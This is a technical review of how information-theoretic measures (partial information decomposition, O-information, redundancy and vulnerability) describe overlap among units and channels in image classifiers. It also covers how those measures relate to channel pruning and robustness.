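The complexity C is 1 if single units provide all the information, and equals the number of units if only the whole layer provides any. Ten units that each switch on for one digit have a complexity of 1. Four units that encode sixteen labels in binary have a complexity of 1.67, because only some distinctions between labels require several units. For the parity of three units with eight activation levels each, the complexity is 2.83.

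The last value is below 3 because Ehrlich and colleagues chose a redundancy rule that counts the possibilities that several units all exclude. C depends on the rule even for the two-bit copy, where it is 1.21 under their rule, exactly 1 under BROJA and 1.5 under the minimum rule.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks with activations quantised to eight levels, or four in some cases. They treated the training set as the whole population, so the results for that set have no sampling error. Their MNIST network had seven fully connected layers, three of them with only five units so that a full decomposition was possible. It reached 95.1% accuracy on test images. Over 20 runs of 100,000 epochs, C fell during training and was lower in each successive five-unit layer.

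They repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10 with a network that had three convolutional layers followed by several fully connected ones. They again decomposed only two fully connected layers of five units, so the result is not direct evidence about convolutional channels. C stayed level or rose slightly until about epoch 10, then fell close to 1, and the later layer again had the lower value. Test accuracy in these ten runs was 68.9%, well below what VGG-16 achieves on CIFAR-10.

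The measure is difficult to extend to wide layers. Ehrlich and colleagues tried decomposing five randomly chosen units from a ten-unit layer, but concluded that such samples give no bound on the true value. A sample can't reveal synergy among more units than it contains, and it can make information look synergistic when a unit outside the sample carries it alone. Merging units into larger groups works better because it does give bounds. If each group has d units, the true complexity lies between the complexity of the groups and d times that value. But for a 512-channel layer merged into five groups, d is about 100, so the upper bound is about 100 times the lower one.

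The trend with depth also depends on the measure. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C, which is based on the smallest sufficient group, with an earlier measure by Reing and colleagues that averages over all groups of a given size. Reing's measure fell only early in training and didn't fall from layer to layer. A five-unit layer where one unit carries the whole label and the others are noise shows why the measures differ. C is 1. A random group of k units includes the informative one with probability k/5, so Reing's measure spreads the information evenly over group sizes one to five and gives an average of 3. It therefore describes how quickly a random selection of units recovers the label, while C describes how few units are enough when they are chosen for their information.

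### Redundancy and vulnerability without a full decomposition

A complexity of 1 leaves open whether one unit carries the information or many do. Gutknecht and colleagues distinguish these cases with two averages that need no redundancy rule, which they call Shannon observables (originally Shannon invariants). One is the degree of redundancy, which they also used to study layer width. The other is the degree of vulnerability, the number of sources that a typical bit can't do without:

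v = Σ I(Xⱼ; T | all the other sources) / I(T; all sources)

Each term is the information about the target that is lost when source j is removed. For three copies of the label, the degree of redundancy is 3 and the vulnerability is 0. For parity, the degree of redundancy is 0 and the vulnerability is 3. The number of mutual informations needed grows only linearly with the number of sources, but each one still involves nearly the whole layer.

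Gutknecht and colleagues calculated both measures for MNIST classifiers with three five-unit layers and eight activation levels. In all ten runs, redundancy about the label rose sharply in the first epoch and ended lower in the first of these layers than in the two deeper ones. The two deeper layers had no consistent order. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and was highest in the first. These results support the trend that Ehrlich and colleagues found and also show that the label becomes available from several units separately. They aren't independent confirmation, though, because Gutknecht and colleagues reused classifiers from that earlier work.

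They also tested vulnerability by setting one unit at a time to zero. A unit's share of the vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the loss in test accuracy. The correlation isn't perfect, partly because vulnerability measures what an ideal observer would lose, not what the trained network would. In a further experiment, they silenced one random unit of a layer on each training pass, which cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 without hurting accuracy. Removing a unit from such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

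The same method also worked on much larger layers in a convolutional autoencoder for faces. The target was the input image, and the sources were individual activations, up to 2,048 in a layer, rather than whole channels. When the narrow middle layer had 128 units, the layers that reconstruct the image had a higher degree of redundancy than layers of the same size that compress it. Vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error.

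That zero vulnerability may reflect a ceiling more than robustness. If a layer can distinguish all 100,000 training images without any one of its activations, vulnerability is zero regardless of what the activations represent. The degree of redundancy is then the sum of the information each activation carries on its own, divided by a constant 16.6 bits. A 512-channel layer could easily reach a ceiling in the same way when the target is the label, which would make vulnerability useless for ranking its channels.

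Both averages can also hide a mixture of opposite patterns. In the example with channels a, b, z and z, redundancy and vulnerability are both 1, the same as if one unit carried all the information alone. Gutknecht and colleagues recommend calculating the averages for chosen subsets when such a mixture matters.

### What a third channel adds

Safaai and colleagues measured groups of three in the convolutional layers of their ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks, again with the output margin as target. In each layer they took the 24 channels with the most individual information about the margin, averaged each grid to one number and sampled up to 1,500 of the 2,024 possible triples. Two quantities describe a triple:

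S₂ = information from the best pair − information from the best single channel

S₃ = information from all three − information from the best pair

The ratio of their averages rose with depth in all three architectures, from about 0.2–0.3 near the input to 0.4–0.55 near the output, most steeply in VGG-16. In a separate set of ten ResNet-18 runs, the ratio, averaged over six layers, doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the trend.

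Safaai and colleagues interpret the rise to mean that task information increasingly requires triples of channels. But S₂ and S₃ also include unique information, so the ratio can rise without any special interaction among three channels. For example, if three uncorrelated channels explain 4%, 2% and 0.5% of the variance in the margin, the Gaussian formulas give a ratio of 0.25. If the channels explain 3%, 2% and 1% instead, the ratio is 0.51. In both cases, the information in the three channels together is almost exactly the sum of the information in each one alone. The ratio rises because the contributions are more equal in the second case, and this rise covers most of the published range.

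Something like this seems likely near the output. In ResNet-18, each class score is a weighted sum of the averaged channels in the last convolutional layer, so the margin combines small contributions from many channels. The triplet result is good evidence that more channels share the task information in later layers, which a pairwise measurement would understate. It is weak evidence for parity-like three-way synergy, because the Gaussian formulas can't detect parity, and selecting channels by their individual information would exclude parity channels anyway.

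### Do these results disagree about depth?

| Study | What it measured | Trend towards the output |
|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | O-information of units and label; fully connected layers of 20 units | From redundancy to synergy |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Units needed per piece of label information; fully connected layers of 5 | Fewer units needed |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | Redundancy and vulnerability about the label; fully connected layers of 5 | More redundancy after the first such layer, less vulnerability |
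| Safaai and colleagues | Gain from a third channel about the output margin; convolutional layers | Larger gain |

Two of these trends suggest that information becomes more collective with depth and two suggest the opposite. The sharpest conflict is between Clauw and Ehrlich, since both studied fully connected networks trained on MNIST. But their measures can disagree even about the same units. The values below are for three channels or units and a label, in bits where a unit applies, and complexity assumes a rule without negative parts:

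| What the three carry | Mean pairwise trade-off | O-information | Complexity | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the label | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Their parity is the label | 0 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One carries the label, two are noise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two determine the label, but no one helps alone | −1.58 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses a label with three equally common values, 0, 1 and 2, and a random number r with the same values. The three channels carry the remainders of r, label + r and label + 2r after division by 3. Every pair of channels is purely synergistic, but the O-information is zero. The layer can lose any one channel without losing information about the label, so synergy does not always make a layer fragile.

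The estimators could widen the gap further. Consider ten units that each switch on for one digit. Their complexity is 1, and their exact O-information with the label is +1.4 bits, which indicates redundancy. Clauw and colleagues don't specify how the digit classes entered the Gaussian calculation. If they entered as the numbers 0 to 9, the label would be a weighted sum of the ten units, and no small group of units would predict it well. With a little noise in each unit, the Gaussian O-information would be strongly negative, and it would fall without limit as the noise shrank. A last layer that separates the digits cleanly could then appear highly synergistic in Clauw's analysis and very simple in Ehrlich's.

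Even within the same convolutional networks, results for pairs and larger groups peak at different depths. Safaai and colleagues applied BROJA to pairs of channels and found that synergy was largest relative to redundancy in the middle layers. The gain from adding a third channel was largest near the output. Riedl and Rosas describe a similar middle-layer peak in language models, also based on pairs, but their sources were attention heads over time rather than channels.

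None of these studies has tested whether convolutional channels carry parity-like information about the label. A network with quantised activations and one convolutional layer of five channels could be fully decomposed if each channel were reduced to one number. Calculating the Gaussian O-information and the triplet ratio for the same channels would then show how much of the apparent disagreement about depth comes from using different measures.

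## Overlap among channels and what removing them shows

Only an intervention can show whether a trained network needs a channel. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai and colleagues use interventions to compare how closely a channel relates to the task with whether other channels in its layer could replace it. The usual idea of an "important" channel combines these two properties.

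### Four scores for each channel

Safaai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, on CIFAR-100. They trained each network five times from different random seeds, for 200 epochs per run. They then scored every channel using a fixed set of 5,000 training images.

Input capture measures how strongly a filter responds to its input, relative to the median filter in its layer. It rises with the variance of the filter's output, s = wᵀΣw, where w is the vector of the filter's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the input patches.

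Peer overlap is the average Gaussian mutual information between a channel and each other channel in its layer. This average can hide a duplicate. In a layer of 512 channels, a channel that has one near copy (a correlation of 0.99) and is unrelated to the rest has a peer overlap of 0.0038 nats. A channel with a correlation of only 0.1 with every other channel has a higher peer overlap, 0.0050 nats, although no single channel could replace it.

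The remaining two scores are Gaussian estimates of information about the output margin T. Task information is what the channel carries about the margin by itself, and the pairwise excess is what a pair adds to its better member:

excess = average of I(T; Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − max[I(T; Cᵢ), I(T; Cⱼ)]

This average covers the ten other channels with the most task information. Under the minimum rule, the excess is the pair's synergy, but channels can have an excess without interacting. If two uncorrelated channels explain 4% and 2% of the margin's variance, their excess is 0.0105 nats, close to the 0.0101 nats that the weaker channel carries alone. The rank correlation of about 0.70 between excess and task information is therefore unsurprising.

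### Input capture and task information separate during training

In the trained networks, input capture and task information were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation within a layer averaged 0.012 over 425 combinations of layer and seed, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Leaving out any one of the three designs made little difference.

In VGG-16, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.72 at initialisation to 0.05 after ten epochs. In another network, it fell more slowly, from 0.71 to 0.39.

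Safaai and colleagues explain the separation with a simplified linear channel. The change in weights that raises input capture fastest points along Σw, towards whatever varies most in the input. The change that raises task information fastest points along

c − (b/D) Σw

where c is the covariance between the input and the margin, b = wᵀc, and D is the variance of the channel including noise. It moves the filter towards features that vary with the margin, and away from those that only add variance.

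Suppose a filter receives two independent features, brightness with variance 9 and texture with variance 1, and the margin depends only on texture. With a weight of 1 on each, the filter's output has variance 10 and explains 10% of the margin's variance, ignoring noise. Doubling the weight on brightness raises the output variance to 37, so input capture goes up, but the share of the margin's variance explained drops below 3%. A filter with no weight on brightness would have the lowest output variance of the three and predict the margin perfectly.

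In an untrained network, the margin probably follows large variations such as brightness, so the same filters would score high on both measures. Training then makes the margin depend on subtler features. The derivation fits this account, but it treats the margin as fixed while the filter changes. In a real network, every filter helps produce the margin.

Safaai and colleagues also sorted channels into groups, once by the two local scores (input capture and peer overlap) and once by the two task scores. Agreement between the two groupings was 0.020, on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 1. Groupings built from the same scores were also unstable. Using 2,000 images instead of 5,000 gave an agreement of only 0.363 with the original groups. This makes 0.36 a fairer upper limit than 1, though 0.020 is still far below it. Because of this instability, a channel's membership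 of a particular group deserves little weight.

### What the margin leaves out

Task information measures how much a channel tells us about the margin, which can differ from how much it tells us about the class. For example, a channel that is on for horses and off for everything else identifies horses perfectly. But if the network is as confident about horses as about other classes, the channel is uncorrelated with the margin and has zero task information.

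The choice of images worsens this problem. All 5,000 come from the training set, where the networks are nearly always right. On such images, the margin mainly measures how confident the network is. Replacing the correct class with the predicted class in the margin's definition left the ranking of channels almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.990.

Safaai and colleagues repeated the comparison with six targets, including the correct class's score, the loss and the label. Input capture had a correlation of at most 0.095 with information about any of them, so its separation from task information doesn't depend on choosing the margin as the target. However, the ranking of channels depended strongly on the target. The ranking by information about the margin had a rank correlation of 0.230 with the one for the correct class's score, and only 0.053 with the one for the label.

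When Issitt and colleagues removed the channels with the most label information, accuracy fell sharply. The finding that margin information is a poor guide to which channels to remove doesn't contradict this result, because the two measures pick out different channels.

### Shared and synergistic information under BROJA

The minimum rule makes redundancy depend only on single channels, so Safaai and colleagues also decomposed pairs with BROJA, using estimates that don't assume Gaussian variables. Shared information, BROJA's measure of redundancy, again correlated with task information, at 0.88 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and 0.81 in MobileNetV2. Its correlation with peer overlap was about 0.35 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Peer overlap is therefore related to shared information about the margin, but much more weakly than a channel's own task information is.

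The results for synergy are harder to reconcile. BROJA's synergy correlated with task information at about −0.55, while the Gaussian excess correlated with it at about +0.70. The two measures would be identical for any given pair if the variables were Gaussian and the target were a single number. Non-Gaussian activations, the way the estimates handle limited data, or a different choice of partners could each explain the disagreement. Until the cause is known, whether informative channels appear more or less synergistic depends on the estimator.

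The ratio of shared to synergistic information stayed below 1 at every depth and was lowest in the middle layers. Every redundancy rule gives the same difference R − S, so all of them would give more synergy than redundancy for an average pair. But the ratio can fall below 1 even when channels don't interact. The two uncorrelated channels that explain 4% and 2% of the margin have a ratio of 0.96 under BROJA, although neither changes what the other indicates about the margin. Sampling error lowers the ratio further because it inflates synergy more than redundancy, and this bias matters most where channels carry little information. The dip in the middle layers could therefore reflect real combinations of channels or simply weak individual channels. Repeating the decomposition with shuffled margins would help distinguish these explanations.

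### Rebuilding a missing channel from its peers

In the first intervention, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time from shallow, middle and deep layers of all three designs. They measured how the loss changed after each removal, without any further training (fine-tuning). For nearly half the channels, removal barely changed the loss or slightly lowered it.

They then replaced the missing channel with a weighted sum of the eight most similar channels in its layer, fitting the weights on the calibration images. If removing a channel raises the loss by 0.010 and the substitute brings the rise down to 0.003, the substitute has undone 70% of the damage. Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the substitute helped 84.3% of the time and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage.

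This is good evidence that much of what a channel does is available elsewhere in its layer. Some of the recovery may come from restoring the channel's average level, which removal also destroys. Replacing the channel with its mean would be a useful control.

Safaai and colleagues also asked what predicts the recovery. Recovery had a rank correlation of 0.423 with how accurately the eight peers reconstruct the channel, compared with 0.225 with task information. Among channels with similar task information, recovery still had a correlation of 0.218 with reconstruction accuracy, but almost no correlation with input capture or task information. Some correlation between accuracy and recovery is unavoidable, however, because a perfect reconstruction must recover all the damage.

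A more demanding test is whether overlap predicts the original damage, with no substitute. It does, but only slightly:

- Ranking channels by low input capture had a correlation of 0.125 with low damage. Adding a measure of how well a few peers explain the channel raised this to 0.171.
- Among pairs of channels with similar input capture, the one with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of cases, where chance would give 50%.
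- Weight magnitude explained 2.5% of the variation in damage within a layer, and input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%.

Correlations here may well be weak even if overlap matters a great deal. Suppose two channels are exact copies and the next layer adds them with a weight of 1 each. Removing one loses no information, but it halves the signal and may do serious damage. Changing the other weight to 2 repairs the network completely. More generally, if the removed channel is a weighted sum of other channels and no rectifier comes between them and the next layer, adjusting that layer's weights can make up for the loss. Removal without fine-tuning leaves those weights fixed, so it tends to understate how replaceable a channel is.

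The number of peers needed to account for a channel also grows with depth. For each channel, Safaai and colleagues searched for the smallest group of peers that explains nearly as much of its variation as all its peers do. Near the input, one peer was enough for 28–48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67–78% reached the search limit of ten. The test doesn't establish that the early channels have near-duplicates, though Safaai and colleagues describe them that way. If all the peers together explain only 20% of a channel's variation and one of them explains 19%, that one peer is enough to pass the test, but the channel has no near copy.

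### Pruning whole networks

In the second intervention, Safaai and colleagues pruned whole networks. They ranked the channels by different scores, removed 10% to 95% of them, and fine-tuned the pruned networks for at most five epochs, with a cap of 200 batches. They summarised each scoring method by the average accuracy the networks retained over a common range of computational savings.

The best local method beat the best task-based method by 8.0 points in ResNet-18, 6.6 in VGG-16 and 10.1 in MobileNetV2, where a point is a hundredth of this average. It also did better in all 11 other combinations of network and data set, by 8.0 points on average. Choosing the best method after seeing the results could make a family of scores look better than it is, but the advantage remained when Safaai and colleagues chose the local method on some seeds and tested it on another.

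VGG-16 is the exception to any broader claim. Plain weight magnitude, which needs no images at all, scored 0.706 there against 0.611 for the best local method. A second comparison added more methods, and the narrower range of savings that they had in common lowered the values:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task-based score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
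| Weight magnitude | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random channels | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

In VGG-16, removing random channels worked better than either family of scores. In ResNet-18, random removal beat magnitude by a wide margin and slightly beat the best task-based score. CHIP, a published method that removes the channels most dependent on their peers, scored far below random removal, with 0.108 in VGG-16 and 0.130 in ResNet-18. This suggests that overlap alone is not a reliable guide to pruning.

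The most likely explanation is that these methods rank all the channels of a network in one list. If scores are lower in one layer than in others, the method can remove almost all of that layer's channels. Random removal avoids this problem because it takes roughly the same share from every layer. When Safaai and colleagues removed the same share from each layer, a score based mainly on input capture was still best in ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a mixture of magnitude and input capture was best in VGG-16. Local scores therefore help to choose between channels in the same layer.

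Much of that help seems to come from input capture. Adding a small penalty for peer overlap improved results only slightly in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The pruning experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using margin information than for using overlap.

Fine-tuning was also very short. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with half the channels removed, extending it from 50 to 200 batches raised accuracy from 21.5% to 45.9% for one of the local methods and from 8.1% to 22.5% for the magnitude method. The local method's lead widened, but both networks were still recovering quickly, so the order could change after full retraining.

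Input capture also has a limitation, because it depends on the same scale before batch normalization that made the variance rankings unstable. Raw weight magnitude has this weakness too. When Safaai and colleagues rescaled the filters, its rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.142. Ordinary training doesn't rescale filters at random, which may be why both scores are useful in practice, but neither is a property of the function the network computes.

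### Rankings that mix layers

Older work had already shown the danger of comparing channels from different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated each unit as on or off, ranked units by their information about the label, and removed them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. They averaged the results over at least 35 networks per setting.

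When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least information about the label did more harm than removing random ones. Within a single layer, the least informative units were usually the safest to remove, at least in networks with rectifiers.

Both results hold because individual units carry more label information in deeper layers. First-layer units detect general features and individually carry little information about the class, so they rank lowest when all the network's units are ranked together, but removing them cuts off the input to every later unit. Second-layer units are individually informative, but many are redundant, so the network can lose some without much harm. Amjad and colleagues recognised this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They concluded that anyone who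 prunes by information should do it one layer at a time.

In the third hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, destroying classification required removing roughly the 250 units ranked individually as most informative, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. The fourth layer thus had considerable redundancy, which became visible only because many units were removed together.

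Amjad and colleagues also suspected synergy in the first layer of this network, where units varied a lot but individually carried little information about the label. This evidence is indirect, because units that vary for reasons unrelated to the class would show the same pattern. They proposed using partial information decomposition to test for synergy.

The link between label information and importance was weaker in networks with batch normalization or sigmoid units. Safaai and colleagues included networks with batch normalization in their rescaling test and used the margin rather than the label as the target, which may partly explain why they view task-based scores less favourably.

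### When almost any subset will do

If many channels can stand in for one another, a random selection should work nearly as well as the whole layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested this on the last layer before the output in networks trained on ImageNet. They picked units at random, trained a new linear classifier on those units for a different data set, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier that used the full layer. Their measure is

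diffused redundancy = 1 − (units needed / units in the layer)

where the units needed are the smallest random selection that reaches, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. For a share of 90%, the results included:

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
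| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

About 205 random units of VGG-16 were enough for CIFAR-10, and about 820 for CIFAR-100. These units belong to a fully connected layer, but in the two ResNets each unit is the average of one channel in the last convolutional layer, so the result there applies directly to channels. Five random selections of the same size gave very similar accuracies, so the redundancy isn't confined to a few special units.

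Nanda and colleagues found that k random units work about as well as the first k principal components, the k directions in which the layer's activity varies most. This kind of redundancy doesn't require duplicate channels. If a layer had 100 channels, each a different random mixture of the same three underlying values, almost any three channels would determine all the others, although no two would be copies. A search for near-identical pairs would find little to remove, even though 97 channels would be superfluous. Safaai and colleagues' finding that deep channels need ten or more peers for a good reconstruction is consistent with this kind of redundancy, but with more than three underlying values.

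Reducing pairwise overlap doesn't necessarily remove this kind of redundancy. Safaai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on overlap, which cut the average overlap from 0.103 to 0.034 nats. Accuracy went from 77.4% to 77.5%. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that most of the overlap wasn't necessary for the network's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that diffused redundancy was unaffected in networks trained with penalties that decorrelate units. Narrowing the layer and retraining did reduce it.

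The table also shows that redundancy depends on the target. In ResNet-50, 90% of the 2,048 channels are dispensable for CIFAR-10, but only 20% are dispensable for distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* reports a related result for intermediate layers, where many different subspaces of a trained network's features each predict the task. Both results rely on newly trained classifiers, so they show that the information is present in many places, but the original network's later layers might still fail without the units they were trained to use.

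### Pruning by information

VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 is a common but lenient test for pruning, because the network is far larger than the data set requires. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) ranked filters by the size of their weights and could remove at least 60% of the filters from any one of the 512-channel layers without affecting accuracy. *Learning to Prune Filters in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) removed more than 95% from some of the later layers, also one layer at a time, with relatively little effect. A method can therefore succeed on this test without measuring redundancy well.

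Results for information-based methods should be read with that in mind. Vu-Van and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning Deep Convolutional Neural Network Using Conditional Mutual Information*, ranked channels with the same kernel-matrix entropy that Yu and colleagues used. They removed more than a third of the filters, and accuracy fell by 0.32%. Guo (2023), in *Automatic Network Pruning via Hilbert Schmidt Independence Criterion Lasso under Information*, used HSIC to approximate the information bottleneck and removed 76% of the parameters, and accuracy rose by 0.40%. *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Network Pruning via Spatial Aura Entropy* (2023) reports accuracies of 93.22% and 93.4% for two pruned versions of a network that started at 93.95%.

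A method that doesn't use mutual information can do just as well on this test. *DADP* (2026) prunes according to activity and reports that VGG-16 keeps its accuracy with up to 92% of its weights removed. The normalised entropy of its layers stayed at 0.85 or more, about the same as in the unpruned network. High entropy shows that the remaining activations still vary, but it doesn't show that they carry the same information about the class.

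Retraining explains part of this success. The spatial-entropy method included 90 epochs of retraining after pruning, compared with at most 200 batches in Safaai and colleagues' experiments. An early study of overlap, *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018), grouped similar filters in VGG-16 and removed the surplus ones. Several early and late layers were very sensitive to pruning at first. After 30 epochs of retraining, accuracy recovered much better from pruning in the late layers than in the early ones. With that much retraining, success depends more on whether the remaining channels give the next layer enough information to relearn its job than on whether the existing network can manage without the removed channel.

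Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, built their method around that question. Their target is the activity of the next layer, not the image, label or margin. A channel can go if the others carry just as much information about the next layer without it:

I(all channels; next layer) = I(all channels except C; next layer)

The method tests candidate channels one at a time instead of estimating these quantities. It removes a channel, retrains the next layer's weights to reproduce that layer's original activations, and checks whether the error returns to its earlier level. If it does, the channel stays out. Accepting a somewhat larger error lets the method remove more channels.

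The method improves on a fixed ranking because it bases each decision on the channels that remain. Given two copies of a channel, it removes the first because the next layer can use the second, then keeps the second because the next layer now needs it. If the next layer needs two channels in combination, removing either one causes an error that retraining can't repair, so the method keeps both. Ranking channels by how much information each one carries about the label on its own would lead to the opposite choice in both cases. *MINT* (2020) had earlier pruned by the strength of the relationship between filters in adjacent layers.

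Preserving everything the next layer does could also preserve activity unrelated to the class. Westphal and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output, so that each layer has to support only the channels kept in the next layer.

Westphal and colleagues' theoretical guarantees are weaker than they first appear. One theorem shows that if no information is lost, some function can reconstruct the next layer from the remaining channels. That function may be too complicated for a single layer of weights followed by a rectifier, although the retraining step tests this directly. They also want the mutual information between the training data and the choice of channels to be high, but their second theorem shows only that it can't exceed the entropy of the data, which is true of any pruning method.

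Westphal and colleagues report better accuracy than competing methods before and after training. They attribute the large margin at high pruning levels to layer collapse, in which a competing method removes an entire layer and leaves a network that can't be trained. Part of the advantage therefore comes from choosing how many channels to remove from each layer. The same factor may explain why random removal beat several carefully designed scores in VGG-16. Skip connections complicate this choice in ResNets because they add the outputs of different layers channel by channel. In *MI-to-Mid Distilled Compression (M2M-DC)* (2025), Rostami and Hailes prune these linked channels as a group, which a score confined to a single layer can't do.

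## Comparing networks: robustness, accuracy and training

Comparing several networks can test whether redundancy makes a network robust, meaning that it keeps its accuracy when images are noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined this in six convolutional networks, including VGG-16. Networks with a higher redundancy rate had steadier accuracy, and Liu and colleagues proposed that measurements on clean images could replace much of the usual testing on degraded ones.

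### Six networks and eight corruptions

The other five networks were AlexNet, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121. Inception V3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, and layers in DenseNet-121 reuse the outputs of many earlier layers. Liu and colleagues tested these networks on CIFAR-10 and on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used clean images and images corrupted in eight ways: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, fog, pixelation and altered contrast. They applied each corruption at four levels of severity and left out a fifth because it makes most networks useless.

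This gives 33 accuracies per network, one for clean images and 32 for corrupted ones. Liu and colleagues summarised them as the mean accuracy on corrupted images, the relative drop from clean accuracy, and the standard deviation of all 33 values.

For the information measurements, they sampled pairs of units from the last pooling layer and sorted each unit's activations into ten bins of equal width. They split each pair's information about the class label into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, then divided each part by the pair's joint information. The three resulting rates add up to 100%. The networks compared as follows on clean images:

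| Network | Redundancy rate | Synergy rate | Unique rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | High | Low | High |
| Inception V3 | Moderate | Lowest | High |
| VGG-16 | Middle | Middle | Low |
| MobileNetV2 | Low | High | Intermediate |
| AlexNet | Low | High | Low |

On both data sets, networks with higher redundancy rates had less accuracy variation, with a rank correlation of −1. Networks with more synergy tended to be less stable, but the strength of this relationship differed between the data sets. The unique rate had no significant relationship with accuracy variation. It rose with mean accuracy on corrupted images, although the statistical evidence was weaker for CIFAR-10.

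Liu and colleagues attribute the high redundancy of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to skip connections and feature reuse, which create overlapping paths through the network. They argue that if noise disrupts some units, others can compensate.

### How much six networks can show

The perfect ranking is unlikely to be due to luck. Six networks can be ranked in 720 orders, so if two rankings are unrelated, the probability that one exactly reverses the other is 1 in 720. Liu and colleagues compared three rates with three measures of robustness, but the probability that at least one of these nine comparisons would match perfectly, in either direction, is still at most 2.5% for each data set.

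However, the networks differ in depth, width, age, connections and training. Any property that puts them in the same order would correlate just as perfectly with stability. The second data set doesn't help much, because it uses the same six designs.

Training alone can make a large difference to accuracy. The networks used pretrained weights from PyTorch, a machine learning library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, one with 76.1% accuracy and one from a newer training recipe with 80.9%. Liu and colleagues don't specify which set they used. It is also unclear where their CIFAR-10 networks came from, since PyTorch reports the accuracy of its classification weights on ImageNet, and a network for ten classes needs at least a new output layer.

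The measure of stability can also favour a network that is less accurate in every condition. Suppose one network classifies 80% of clean images correctly, 70% of images in half the corrupted conditions and 50% in the other half, while a second network classifies 45%, 40% and 30% correctly. The second network's standard deviation is about 5 points and the first's is about 10, so the second counts as twice as stable. A network that always guessed would count as even more stable. Mean accuracy on corrupted images is closer to what a user would want from a robust network.

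### A redundancy rate that can miss overlap

Liu and colleagues say that they use I-min, but their formula is the minimum rule, under which redundancy doesn't depend on how the units relate to each other. The redundancy *rate* does depend on it to some extent, because the joint information is in the denominator. If I₁ is the weaker unit's information about the label, I₂ the stronger unit's and J their joint information, then

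redundancy rate = I₁ / J

unique rate = (I₂ − I₁) / J

synergy rate = (J − I₂) / J

Four pairs of units show how these rates behave, with information in nats:

| Relation between the units | I₁ | I₂ | J | Redundancy rate | Unique rate | Synergy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal, about separate parts of the label | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
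| The weaker is a noisier copy of the stronger | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Unequal, about separate parts of the label | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The units in the second pair share no information, yet their redundancy rate is 50%. The third pair's rate is only 25%, even though its stronger unit provides all the information the weaker one does. A network could therefore rank higher on redundancy because its units are more equally informative, even if they overlap less.

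Switching to the real I-min would not remove this problem, since I-min also treats equal amounts of information as shared in cases like the second pair. BROJA would give that pair no redundancy, so it would be a better test of whether the more stable networks really have more overlap in the information their units carry about the label.

### Unique information and accuracy

Liu and colleagues interpret a high unique rate as a sign that units specialise. On clean and mildly corrupted images, the more accurate networks usually had higher unique rates. The trend disappeared at corruption severities 3 and 4, where accuracy fell sharply.

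Under the minimum rule, though, the unique part is just the difference between the amounts of information the two units carry, so the second pair in the table has a unique rate of zero even though it is perfectly specialised. Dividing the average difference over all pairs in a layer by twice the average information per unit gives the Gini coefficient, which Issitt and colleagues used to measure how unevenly label information is spread. The finding is therefore better stated as a link between accuracy and unevenness. It fits with the more uneven layers that Issitt and colleagues found in trained networks, but it doesn't show that different units have learned different things.

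"Unit" may also mean different things in different networks. In ResNet-50, the last pooling layer averages each channel over the whole image, leaving 2,048 numbers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* shows that VGG-16 keeps a seven-by-seven grid for each of its 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers. Liu and colleagues don't mention averaging each grid. If they sampled the numbers directly, a unit was a whole channel in ResNet-50 but only one position of a channel in VGG-16.

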